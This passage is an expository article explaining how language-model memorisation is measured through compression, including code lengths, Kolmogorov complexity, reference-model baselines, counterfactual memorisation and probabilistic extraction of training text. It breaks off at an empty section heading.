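# Memorisation as compression: how to measure what a neural network's weights keep of its training data

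## Code lengths and what a network keeps from its training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible continuation. Its developers train it on a collection of texts, the training data, by running the network over the texts and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. After training, the parameters hold a good deal of general knowledge about spelling, grammar and the world. They also hold some detail from particular documents, occasionally enough for the network to reproduce a passage word for word. Researchers call this retention of particular documents memorisation.

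How much a network has memorised matters to people whose private data or copyrighted work was used to train it. It also bears on the old statistical question of how closely a model can fit its data and still do well on new cases. Compression is one way to measure memorisation. If someone can encode a training text in fewer bits with the trained network than without it, the network holds information about that text, and the number of bits saved measures how much. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of memorisation on this idea.

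### Tokens, loss and held-out data

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces from a fixed list that are often a word or part of a word. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or close to 1,900 tokens per parameter. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network occupies 256 billion bits, or about 0.017 bits per training token, so it can hold at most part of the training text verbatim.

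At each position in a text, the network assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Training reduces the average of this loss over the training data, called the training loss. Developers also keep some text from the same sources out of training, and the loss on this held-out data shows how well the network predicts text that had no part in setting its parameters. The held-out loss is usually somewhat higher than the training loss. The difference, called the generalisation gap, is a first hint of memorisation, but both losses are averages, so a network can have a tiny gap and still store a few passages word for word.

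### A predictive model is a compressor

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each one conditional on the tokens before it. The model's probability for the whole text is the product, 1/64. The code length of a text under a model is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, here

−log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/8) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

Only two binary strings have length 1, only four have length 2, and so on, so a code can give short descriptions to only a few texts, much as a probability distribution can give high probabilities to only a few. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for every probability distribution there is a code whose lengths are −log₂ of the probabilities, rounded up to whole bits, and that for every code a receiver can decode without separators there is a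 matching distribution. A compressor such as gzip therefore amounts to a probability model of the files it handles.

Arithmetic coding is the standard technique for turning a model's probabilities into a compressed file, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) notes. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. In the example, suppose the first token's share is the upper half, from 1/2 to 1. The second token, with probability 1/4, might get the second quarter of that half, from 5/8 to 3/4. The third might get the last eighth of what remains, from 47/64 to 48/64. The binary fractions that begin 0.101111 fill exactly this interval, so the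 six digits 101111 identify the text. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and at each step picks the token whose share contains the number. Intervals seldom match binary fractions this exactly, but the mismatch adds only a bit or two to the entire text, and rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic adds almost nothing, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

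The code length of a text is the sum of −log₂ *p* over its tokens. Apart from the unit, this is the total cross-entropy loss on the text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also states, so lowering the loss shortens the code. Most training software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its figures by 0.693 converts them to bits. A loss of 2.0 per token is therefore about 2.9 bits per token, or about 2,900 bits for a passage of 1,000 tokens.

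Delétang and colleagues tested this on the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Gzip shrank the file to 32.3% of its size. Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, shrank it to 8.9%, even though it received the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. Under the same restriction, gzip managed only 48.1%. But the probabilities have to suit the material. On random data, Llama 2's output was 103.2% of the original size, and that of a network with 3.2 million parameters trained only on Wikipedia was 224%. The 8.9% figure also excludes the network itself, which the receiver needs. Counting two bytes for each parameter brings Llama 2's total to 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the size of the original file.

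### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

The entropy of a source with known probabilities is the average code length of its outputs under those probabilities. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length, so entropy is the limit of compression. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads one time in five has an entropy of 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.72 bits per toss. Cross-entropy is the average code length when the code is based on a model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is never smaller than the entropy.

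Entropy is a property of a source and does not measure how much information a single text contains. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the extreme example of a source that emits only two messages, which has an entropy of at most 1 bit however long and intricate each message is. The paper quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, who thought that the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel. The same problem arises in measuring memorisation, because the question concerns a particular passage in a particular network's training data, and there is no obvious source to average over.

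Kolmogorov's alternative, which Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s, applies to individual strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. For example, a short program can compute the first million digits of pi from an infinite series, so their complexity is far less than the 3.3 million bits needed to write them out at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each. Changing the program to print a billion digits adds only the few bits needed to specify the larger number.

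A list of a million random digits, by contrast, can almost never be compressed by much. The RAND Corporation had produced such a list by the time Brown (1948) ran four statistical tests on it in *Some Tests on the Randomness of a Million Digits*. In *Random digit challenge*, Nelson (2002) converted the list into a binary file of a little over 400 kilobytes, or about 3.3 million bits, and found no compressor that could shrink it. Nelson then challenged anyone to write a program that reproduces the file and is smaller than it, counting any data the program needs. Nobody had succeeded by the time of Nelson's *The Million Random Digit Challenge* (2009). One idea raised there was to find the digits inside pi and store only their position, but the position would usually have about as many digits as the list itself. Such methods fail on nearly every string because there are too few short programs: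 fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than *k* bits shorter than itself. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on random data is therefore below one in a million.

The definition depends on the choice of programming language, or more abstractly of machine, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A short Java program for a string can be turned into a LISP program by putting a translator in front of it, so the complexity in LISP exceeds the complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. The same holds in the other direction. The constant is negligible for a long string but can outweigh everything else for a single sentence, so saying that a sentence has a complexity of 90 bits does not mean very much without specifying the language.

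A more serious limit is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one could. Then another program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to state. Unless the fixed part is absurdly long, the program is far shorter than a million bits, and yet it prints a string that no program so short can print. (If the fixed part is that long, a larger number than a million brings the contradiction back.)

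Measuring any description that reproduces the data still gives an upper bound on its complexity. For the gigabyte of Wikipedia, gzip gives a bound of roughly 323 million bytes. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* rewards smaller totals, including the decompressor, under limits on time and memory. Its record fell from 116.7 million bytes in July 2019 to 110.8 million in September 2024. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a ranking with no prize money, has an entry at 107.3 million. Nobody can tell how far the true value lies below these bounds, and the gap may be vast. Gzip relies on repetitions, and the digits of pi have hardly any, so it compresses them about as badly as RAND's list of random digits, even though a short program can generate them.

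Code lengths from a language model are upper bounds of the same sort. Measuring memorisation involves subtracting one code length from another, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low.

### Minimum description length

Llama 2's 1,408.9% raises the matter of when a model is worth the cost of its own description. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, settles it with a sum. Among the candidate models *H* for some data *D*, choose the one that minimises

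L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*),

where L(*H*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and L(*D*|*H*) is the code length of the data under the model. A description of this form is a two-part code, since the sender transmits the model first and then the data with its help.

A plain list of 10,000 coin tosses, 2,000 of them heads, takes 10,000 bits. The sender can instead transmit the number of heads, which is one of 10,001 possibilities and so takes 14 bits, and then encode the tosses with a probability of 1/5 for heads, which takes 7,219 bits. The total is 7,233 bits. A slightly richer model lets the probability of heads depend on the previous toss. It needs a second number, which adds about 14 bits, and if the tosses are independent it will hardly shorten the encoded tosses, so the simpler model is better by the MDL criterion. In the most elaborate model, each toss depends on all the tosses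 before it. As Grünwald points out, such a model can fit the record so closely that it gives every outcome a probability of 1. The encoded tosses then take almost no bits, but the description of the model has to contain the outcomes themselves, so nothing is saved overall. On 10,000 new tosses of the same coin, the simple model would again need about 7,200 bits, while the elaborate one would be of no use. Statisticians call this overfitting and use held-out data to detect it.

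Grünwald warns that anyone who has seen a string can always devise a code that represents it by the single digit 1. A short code is therefore evidence of regularity only if its designer fixed the code before seeing the data. A trained network fails this condition on its training data, because training shaped the code to fit them. When the network gives a training passage a short code, the parameters may store some of the information that the code leaves out, like the coin tosses in the overgrown model.

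L(*H*) is the difficult term for a network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, observe that a network's true complexity can be much smaller than its parameter count suggests. The fourteenfold figure for Llama 2 is therefore a crude bound. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, add that the sender must round the parameters to some precision, and that this choice affects the balance between the two parts. They favour a prequential code, which encodes each item with a model trained on the items before it and so never transmits the parameters.

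### Where the saved bits come from

Morris and colleagues describe a training example that asks for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the answer, a 31-digit number. Encoding the answer digit by digit takes about 103 bits. If a trained network reduces this to 5 bits, it may have stored the digits, or it may be able to multiply, in which case it would have done just as well without the example. If the answer were a random 31-digit number, a saving of 98 bits could only come from the training data, because no rule yields those digits.

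The division depends on what the network can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract and a remainder that looks random to that observer. Its standard example is the output of a strong pseudorandom generator. A short program produces this output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small, but no efficient procedure can predict it noticeably better than chance without the generator's secret starting value. Similarly, a network that cannot multiply would have to store the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ because it could not compute them.

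The code length is 5 bits in either case, so it can't measure memorisation by itself. To measure memorisation, one has to split the bits that a network saves on its training data into those that come from regularities that hold beyond that data and those that come from the particular training items. Morris and colleagues call the second part unintended memorisation.

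## Separating memorised bits from general knowledge

General knowledge can shorten the code for ordinary prose as well as for arithmetic. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Both can recite it, but the German speaker could have guessed many of the words without seeing the paragraph, so the English speaker had to memorise more.

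A measure of memorisation needs a baseline, which is the code length the passage would have under a model with the same general knowledge that had never seen the passage. Such a model is seldom available, so researchers have used various others instead. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no universally accepted definition of memorisation. Much of the difference between definitions that compare a model with a baseline comes from the choice of baseline.

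### An observer who knows the source

In the statistical definition, the baseline is an observer who knows the true source of the data, meaning the exact probability of every possible document, but has not seen the training data. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) expresses memorisation as the mutual information between the data *X* and the trained model *M*, given the source *P*:

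I(*X*; *M* | *P*) = H(*X* | *P*) − H(*X* | *M*, *P*).

H(*X* | *P*) is the average number of bits the observer needs to write down the training data when they know only the source. H(*X* | *M*, *P*) is the average number they need when they also have the trained model. The difference is how much the observer learns from the model about these particular data, beyond what is true of the source in general.

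Suppose every document in a collection ends with a random six-digit reference number. The observer knows the format but can't guess the digits, which contain about 20 bits of information per document. If the weights reveal the number for one document in ten and nothing about the others, the mutual information is about 2 bits per document. The documents' grammar adds nothing to this figure, however much of it the weights hold, because the observer already knew it. Brown and colleagues, who use this definition to prove that some tasks require memorisation, note that a learner given the source from the start could produce an optimal predictor without using the data, and the mutual information would then be zero.

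Morris and colleagues use this quantity as their statistical definition of unintended memorisation. The weights hold a total of I(*X*; *M*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *M*) bits about the data, and subtracting unintended memorisation from this total gives generalisation.

An auditor cannot apply the definition directly to a language model, because they have only one dataset and one model and do not know the true distribution of English web pages.

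### A definition for single items

Morris and colleagues therefore look for a definition of memorisation with three properties. It should exclude whatever a model can produce by general ability, such as the answer to a multiplication. It should apply to an individual item, such as one email, and not only to a probability distribution over emails. It should also depend only on the finished model and the item, because outsiders often know nothing about the training. A test that only checks whether a model outputs a passage lacks the first property, since it would count the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ as memorised.

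Their solution is to replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. Let K(*x* | *θ*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when the program can consult the model *θ*. The reference model stands for general knowledge and the target model is the one under examination. The unintended memorisation of *x* is then

K(*x* | reference) − K(*x* | reference, target).

In the second term the program can consult both models, so the difference counts only what the target model adds.

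Averaged over datasets and training runs, this definition agrees with the statistical one up to a constant that does not grow with the number of items. Morris and colleagues give the constant as twice the complexity of the joint distribution of items and trained models. For a real training procedure, that could be far more than the few hundred bits being measured in a passage. The theorem is a good reason to think that the two definitions describe the same thing, but it provides no useful error bar for a single passage.

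### The working formula

Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Morris and colleagues substitute code lengths. For the first term they use the code length under the reference model. For the second they use whichever of the two models gives the shorter code:

memorised bits = −log₂ p_ref(*x*) + log₂ max(p_target(*x*), p_ref(*x*)).

A 50-token training passage might take 150 bits to encode under the reference model (3 bits per token) and 10 bits under the target model (0.2 bits per token). The target model gives the higher probability, so it supplies the second term, and the passage has 150 − 10 = 140 memorised bits. A common software licence of the same length might take 10 bits under both models. None of it would count as memorised, although the target model predicts it as well as the first passage. If the target model needed 165 bits for the first passage, the maximum would select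 the reference model and the result would also be zero.

The formula leaves out the one bit a sender would need to tell the receiver which model to use, but this hardly matters for a passage with 140 memorised bits. The formula's maximum, however, biases averages upward. Suppose two texts that neither model has seen each take 150 bits to encode under the reference model, and 140 and 160 bits under the target model. The formula gives 10 memorised bits for one and 0 for the other, an average of 5, although neither text was memorised. Applying the formula to held-out text from the same source shows how large this bias is.

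The 140 bits may be spread unevenly over the passage. Leaving out the maximum lets one calculate the difference token by token. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a training text that contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models assign a high probability to "is" after "phone number", so that word adds almost nothing to the difference, however high the target model's probability is. Nearly all of the difference comes from the digits. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of tokens with the largest differences accounted for between 30% and 89% of the sum of all positive differences.

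Zhang, Shang and Li also checked these differences against models trained with and without particular sequences. They used a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters to identify the tokens that a model with 6.9 billion parameters predicted better because a sequence was in its training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the difference between the paired models scored 0.95, and the larger model's own confidence scored 0.48. In this test, a low loss alone could not be used to identify what a network had learned from a particular item.

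### What the reference model should and should not know

The ideal reference model matches the target model's knowledge of the subject but was not trained on the item. Zhang, Shang and Li set a slightly weaker requirement, that the reference model be competent in the domain and have had less exposure to the item than the target model had.

If the reference model lacks competence in the domain, the estimate of memorisation is too high. This happens easily with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its discharge letters and uses the original model as the reference. The fine-tuned model has learned how discharge letters usually go, which shortens the code even for letters it has never seen. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a generic reference model does not discount this learning, so a model that has only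 learned its task well appears to have memorised its training letters.

The estimate is too low if the reference model has also memorised the item. Suppose the reference model in the 50-token example was trained on a larger collection that includes the passage, and that this reduced its code length from 150 to 90 bits. The formula now gives 80 memorised bits instead of 140, although the target model has not changed.

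A reference model trained on a different collection may still have seen the item being tested, as seems to have happened in an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. They took 10,000 strings that earlier work had classed as memorised by Pythia-1B, an open language model, and tested them on OLMo-1B, a model of similar size trained on a different collection. OLMo-1B reproduced 38.52% of the strings at least as accurately as Pythia-1B. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context. This is convincing for many of their examples, such as a run of consecutive dates or a list of numbered variable names. But both models also perfectly completed a string containing a 64-character cryptographic checksum for a file of web code. A language model of this size is very unlikely to be able to work out a checksum. Both models had probably memorised it, since the same line of code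 appears on a great many web pages.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use two reference models, and both can suffer from this problem. One has the same number of parameters as the target model but was trained on the entire dataset, while the target model saw only part of it. This requires one additional training run for each model size. The reference model spreads its limited storage over much more text, so it can hold little about most individual items, which should keep the error small. However, as the target model's training set grows towards the entire dataset, the two models become practically the same, and the measured memorisation shrinks towards zero regardless of how much the target model's weights hold.

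The other reference model, called the oracle, is the one with the lowest loss on the evaluation data, and it may be much larger than the target model. Using it requires training such a model or already having one. The oracle is the nearest practical equivalent of the observer who knows the source, but it can hide memorisation in a small target model. Suppose a passage takes 150 bits to encode with a small model that has not seen it and 120 bits with the oracle. If training on the passage brings the small model down to 125 bits, it has stored about 25 bits about the passage, but the formula gives zero because the oracle still needs fewer bits. Similarly, an oracle that can multiply needs few bits to encode the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, so the formula gives zero even if the small model can't multiply and has stored the digits one by one.

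### Retraining without the item

A more direct baseline is the same kind of model trained without the item. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define an item's counterfactual memorisation as the average performance on that item of models trained on it, minus the average performance of models trained without it. They measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was correct. Using log₂ *p* instead would give the difference in bits.

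The researchers trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of roughly 300. This let them use the same 400 models for every document, since retraining for each one separately would have been impractical. The models still had only about 112 million parameters, because few people could afford to train a large model hundreds of times.

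Unusual text scored highest. One news report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that including it in the training data raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. Two notices about stock options that differed mainly in the company and the prices scored about 0.04 each.

The low scores for repeated text are intentional, but they can mislead. If a private letter occurs a hundred times in the training data, removing one copy hardly changes the model, so each copy may score close to zero even though the model can recite the letter. An auditor would have to remove all the copies at once. The scores are also averages over many models, so they describe a training procedure rather than a single trained network. Morris and colleagues wanted to avoid this limitation, but they still regard counterfactual memorisation as a special case of their own definition, in which the reference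 is another model of the same family.

When training passes over the data many times, a model's loss on an item left out of its training data first falls, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as it overfits to other items. The version of counterfactual memorisation that Ghosh and colleagues describe compares models trained with and without the item after the same number of passes. They propose a stricter measure, contextual memorisation, whose baseline is the lowest loss that the model trained without the item reaches at any time.

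For example, suppose a model trained without a certain passage encodes it in 120 bits after five passes through the training data, its lowest code length, and in 150 bits after fifty. A model trained with the passage encodes it in 60 bits after fifty passes. Counterfactual memorisation is then 150 − 60 = 90 bits, and contextual memorisation is 120 − 60 = 60 bits. Ghosh and colleagues divide each by its baseline, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0.5. The 30-bit difference comes from the first model getting worse at predicting the passage, not from anything the second model has stored. Contextual memorisation never starts earlier or comes out higher than counterfactual memorisation, because the minimum code length it uses as a baseline can't exceed the code length at any point in training.

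The choice of measure can reverse the order in which a network appears to memorise strings. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on an artificial language and followed three strings of different frequency. The network memorised the most frequent string first by a fixed threshold on the loss, after 6 passes, and the others after 10 and 12, but it memorised the rarest string first by the counterfactual and contextual measures. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so the network can predict it well without having seen it, and its training loss has to fall further before these two measures count it as memorised.

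### Cheaper substitutes

Measuring exact contextual memorisation requires a separate training run for each item, with the loss recorded after every pass. To avoid this, Ghosh and colleagues take a held-out string that is as frequent in the artificial language as the item and use its lowest loss as the baseline. This assumes that frequency determines how learnable a string is, which they acknowledge may fail when equally frequent strings differ in complexity. The shortcut is also harder to apply to ordinary prose, because most long passages occur only once and so have the same frequency.

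Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, manage without a second model. They divide a training passage into a prefix *p* and a continuation *s*, and count the passage as memorised if

P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*.

P(*s*) is the average probability of the continuation after prefixes drawn at random from the training data, and *m* and *n* are thresholds. Prior-aware memorisation uses the condition on *m* to remove passages the model would hardly ever produce, and the ratio to remove continuations that are likely almost anywhere, such as "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by". The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is again a number of saved bits, but here the saving comes from the prefix. A sentence ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, or about 1.5 bits, while a piece of markup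 ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052, or about 12 bits.

The method needs no training, only the probabilities of each continuation after 5,000 random prefixes. Tiwari and colleagues repeated the measurement five times. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the condition on *m* failed the one on the ratio. They also compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, retraining a small model without each one, and found a correlation of 0.71. That is high enough to make the ratio useful for ranking passages, as they recommend, but not for measuring how many bits the model memorised.

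The ratio is misleading when a rule determines the continuation from the prefix. A model that can multiply gives the correct digits a high probability after "2¹⁰⁰ =" and almost none after a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous and the test counts arithmetic as memorisation. The test can also miss memorisation, because training on a passage may make the continuation more likely after other prefixes too, which raises P(*s*) and lowers the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold *n* separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy to predict, but this does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. They also caution that random prefixes from the original training data may give a biased P(*s*) for a model that has since been trained to follow instructions.

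### Adding up the items

Someone who has measured every item may want a total for the dataset. Morris and colleagues prove that if the items *X*₁, *X*₂, … are independent given the source, then

Σ I(*X*ᵢ; *M* | *P*) ≤ I(*X*; *M* | *P*) ≤ H(*M*).

The sum over the items is thus a lower bound on how much of the whole dataset the model has memorised, and the amount memorised can't exceed the information content of the weights.

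The sum of the per-item scores can be less than the total memorised because weights may hold information about several items jointly. Suppose the training data contain the birthdays of two strangers, and the weights store only the number of days from one birthday to the other. This reveals nothing about either birthday alone, so both items score zero. But it saves about 8.5 bits for the pair, since anyone who learns one birthday can work out the other.

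The inequality requires the training examples to be independent. If the passage with 140 memorised bits occurs twice in the dataset, the sum counts 280 bits, although the weights need to hold only 140, so duplicates have to be removed before summing. Even without duplicates, the inequality applies only to the exact mutual information. A total computed with the working formula may be too high because it includes the reference model's errors and the upward bias of the maximum.

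### Memorised bits in web text

Morris and colleagues applied the working formula to FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, which they cut into sequences of 64 tokens. FineWeb had already been carefully deduplicated, but cutting the pages this short made 1–2% of the sequences duplicates, so they deduplicated again. They then trained models of many sizes on training sets of many sizes and calculated the memorised bits for each combination.

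The memorised bits, measured against the oracle, first rose as the training set grew and then fell. The network can store a small training set almost completely, so additional sequences add to the total. As the network approaches its capacity, which Morris and colleagues had measured on random strings, the total levels off and each sequence gets a smaller share. The loss on held-out text began to fall only at about this point, at roughly 100,000 sequences depending on model size. With still larger training sets, the total declined. Morris and colleagues explain this as the network replacing details of single sequences with patterns useful for many.

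The explanation is plausible, but the baseline probably accounts for some of the decline. Morris and colleagues observe that, on large training sets, the small models do worse on average than the oracle. The formula then returns zero for many sequences, regardless of what the weights have stored about them. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar trend using baselines from strings outside the training data. When they increased the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings, the average contextual and counterfactual scores per string fell. This supports the claim that each item's share shrinks, but it doesn't show whether the total shrinks too.

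Memorisation also varied widely between sequences. In a model with 20 million parameters trained on 65,536 mostly English sequences, the sequences with the rarest words tended to have the most memorised bits, and 17 of the 20 most memorised contained text in other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. This fits the high counterfactual scores that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found for multilingual text and text in capitals. General patterns are little help in predicting a sequence unlike the rest of the data, so the network can only predict it well by storing it.

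In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute the idea that networks memorise first and generalise once they are full. They used an artificial language for which the baseline is known exactly, so they needed no reference model. Each string consists of six words from a vocabulary of 60, and encoding it by uniform guessing takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ equally likely strings, so a model that has learned only the grammar uses log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits. Any reduction below 20.93 bits on a training string must come from memorising particular strings.

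Wang and colleagues trained three small networks for a million steps each. At first, the code lengths of training and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits. In the smallest network, they stayed near that value. In the two larger ones, the code lengths later dropped below it for training strings and rose for held-out strings. So generalisation came first within each training run. This conflicts less with the FineWeb result than it may seem, because Morris and colleagues compared networks after long training on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each network over time on a single dataset.

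## Testing whether a passage comes out word for word

Someone whose letter was in the training data may care more about whether the network will print it than about how many bits the network holds about it. Researchers usually check this with discoverable extraction, in which they prompt a model with the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Developers routinely report the results when they release a language model, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024).

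### The basic test

In the usual version of the test, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document and splits them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model receives the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at each position. The passage passes only if all 50 generated tokens match the suffix. The extraction rate is the share of sampled training passages that pass.

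The suffix has to be long enough that a model could seldom complete it from general knowledge of the language. *How much more extraction risk do we find*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence. Pythia's developers used 32 tokens each for the prefix and suffix, and some researchers have tried prefixes of up to 500 tokens, which give the model more context for picking out the right passage. Two extraction rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same prefix and suffix lengths.

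The test suits base models, whose only training is to continue text. A chat model is also trained to answer its user, so it may respond to half a paragraph of a novel by discussing the novel. For this reason, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested only base models. If a chat model fails to continue a passage, its weights may still contain that passage.

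Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prefix, so one attempt per passage is enough. But choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B a probability of 0.4. After A, ten tokens are equally likely, at 0.1 each, while after B, a single token has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a pair with a probability of 0.05, although the most probable pair starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

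Hayes and colleagues found a case like this in Pythia 12B, a base model with 12 billion parameters. Each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix was the model's most probable next token, but the 37th was the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different token and never returned to the training text. With the correct 37th token, it would have reproduced the whole suffix, because every later token was again the most probable. When tokens were sampled according to their probabilities, the model produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

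### The probability of the exact suffix

Language model users usually get randomly sampled text, and they can ask more than once. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with the extraction probability *q*, the probability that the model produces the exact suffix in one sample after the prefix, an approach known as probabilistic extraction. They mostly used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities.

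Calculating *q* requires no sampling. The tester runs the model once over all 100 tokens, which gives the probability of each suffix token given the true tokens before it. For top-*k* sampling, they set the probabilities outside the top 40 to zero and scale up the rest to add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens gives *q*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It multiplies the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

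A product of 50 probabilities is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, *q* is only about 0.005. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *q* is at least 0.001, which requires the token probabilities to have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87.

Someone who samples once fails with probability 1 − *q*. If they sample *n* times independently, they fail every time with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of getting the suffix at least once is

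1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each sample has probability *q* of reproducing the passage, getting it at least once with probability *p* takes at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with it. The table gives some example values and the code length −log₂ *q*.

| Extraction probability *q* | Code length of the suffix | Samples for an even chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
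|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 5 |
| 0.162 | 2.6 bits | 4 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 bits | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

The greedy extraction rate understates what a user can extract by sampling many times and overstates what a user will see in a few samples. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence that was in Pythia's training data. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy extraction rate was 1.3%. With unlimited samples, the rate rose to 9.04%, but could go no higher because *q* is exactly zero for any suffix with a token outside the top 40. When a passage counted as extracted only if the user had at least an even chance of producing it, the rate matched the greedy one only after more than 17 samples. When the required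 chance was 99.9%, it took more than 169.

The greedy rate can also rank models wrongly. On the Enron emails, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But under random sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples.

### Extraction probability and code length

The model gives the suffix probability *q* after the prefix, so the suffix's code length is −log₂ *q* bits. The extraction test and the compression measure are therefore based on the same quantity. A threshold of *q* = 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits for the whole suffix, or 0.2 bits per token.

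When *q* is small, it takes about 0.693 × 2ᴸ samples to have an even chance of producing the passage at least once, where *L* is its code length in bits. Each bit that training removes from the code length halves the number of samples needed. The passage in the earlier example, which takes 150 bits under the reference model and 10 bits under the target model, would come out of the target model about once in 1,000 attempts and practically never out of the reference model.

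The match is exact only if the code uses the same probabilities as the sampling. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 shortens the code slightly if every suffix token is among the 40 most likely, and makes it infinitely long if any token is not. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues object to extraction-based definitions. They argue that what a model has memorised should not depend on how someone samples from it.

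A more important difference is that the extraction probability gives only the target model's code length, with no baseline to subtract it from. The software licence that takes 10 bits under both models would meet the threshold for extraction even though it has no memorised bits. Conversely, a passage that takes 150 bits under the baseline model and 60 under the target model has 90 memorised bits, but an extraction test could miss it because random sampling would produce it only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

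### Copies with small differences

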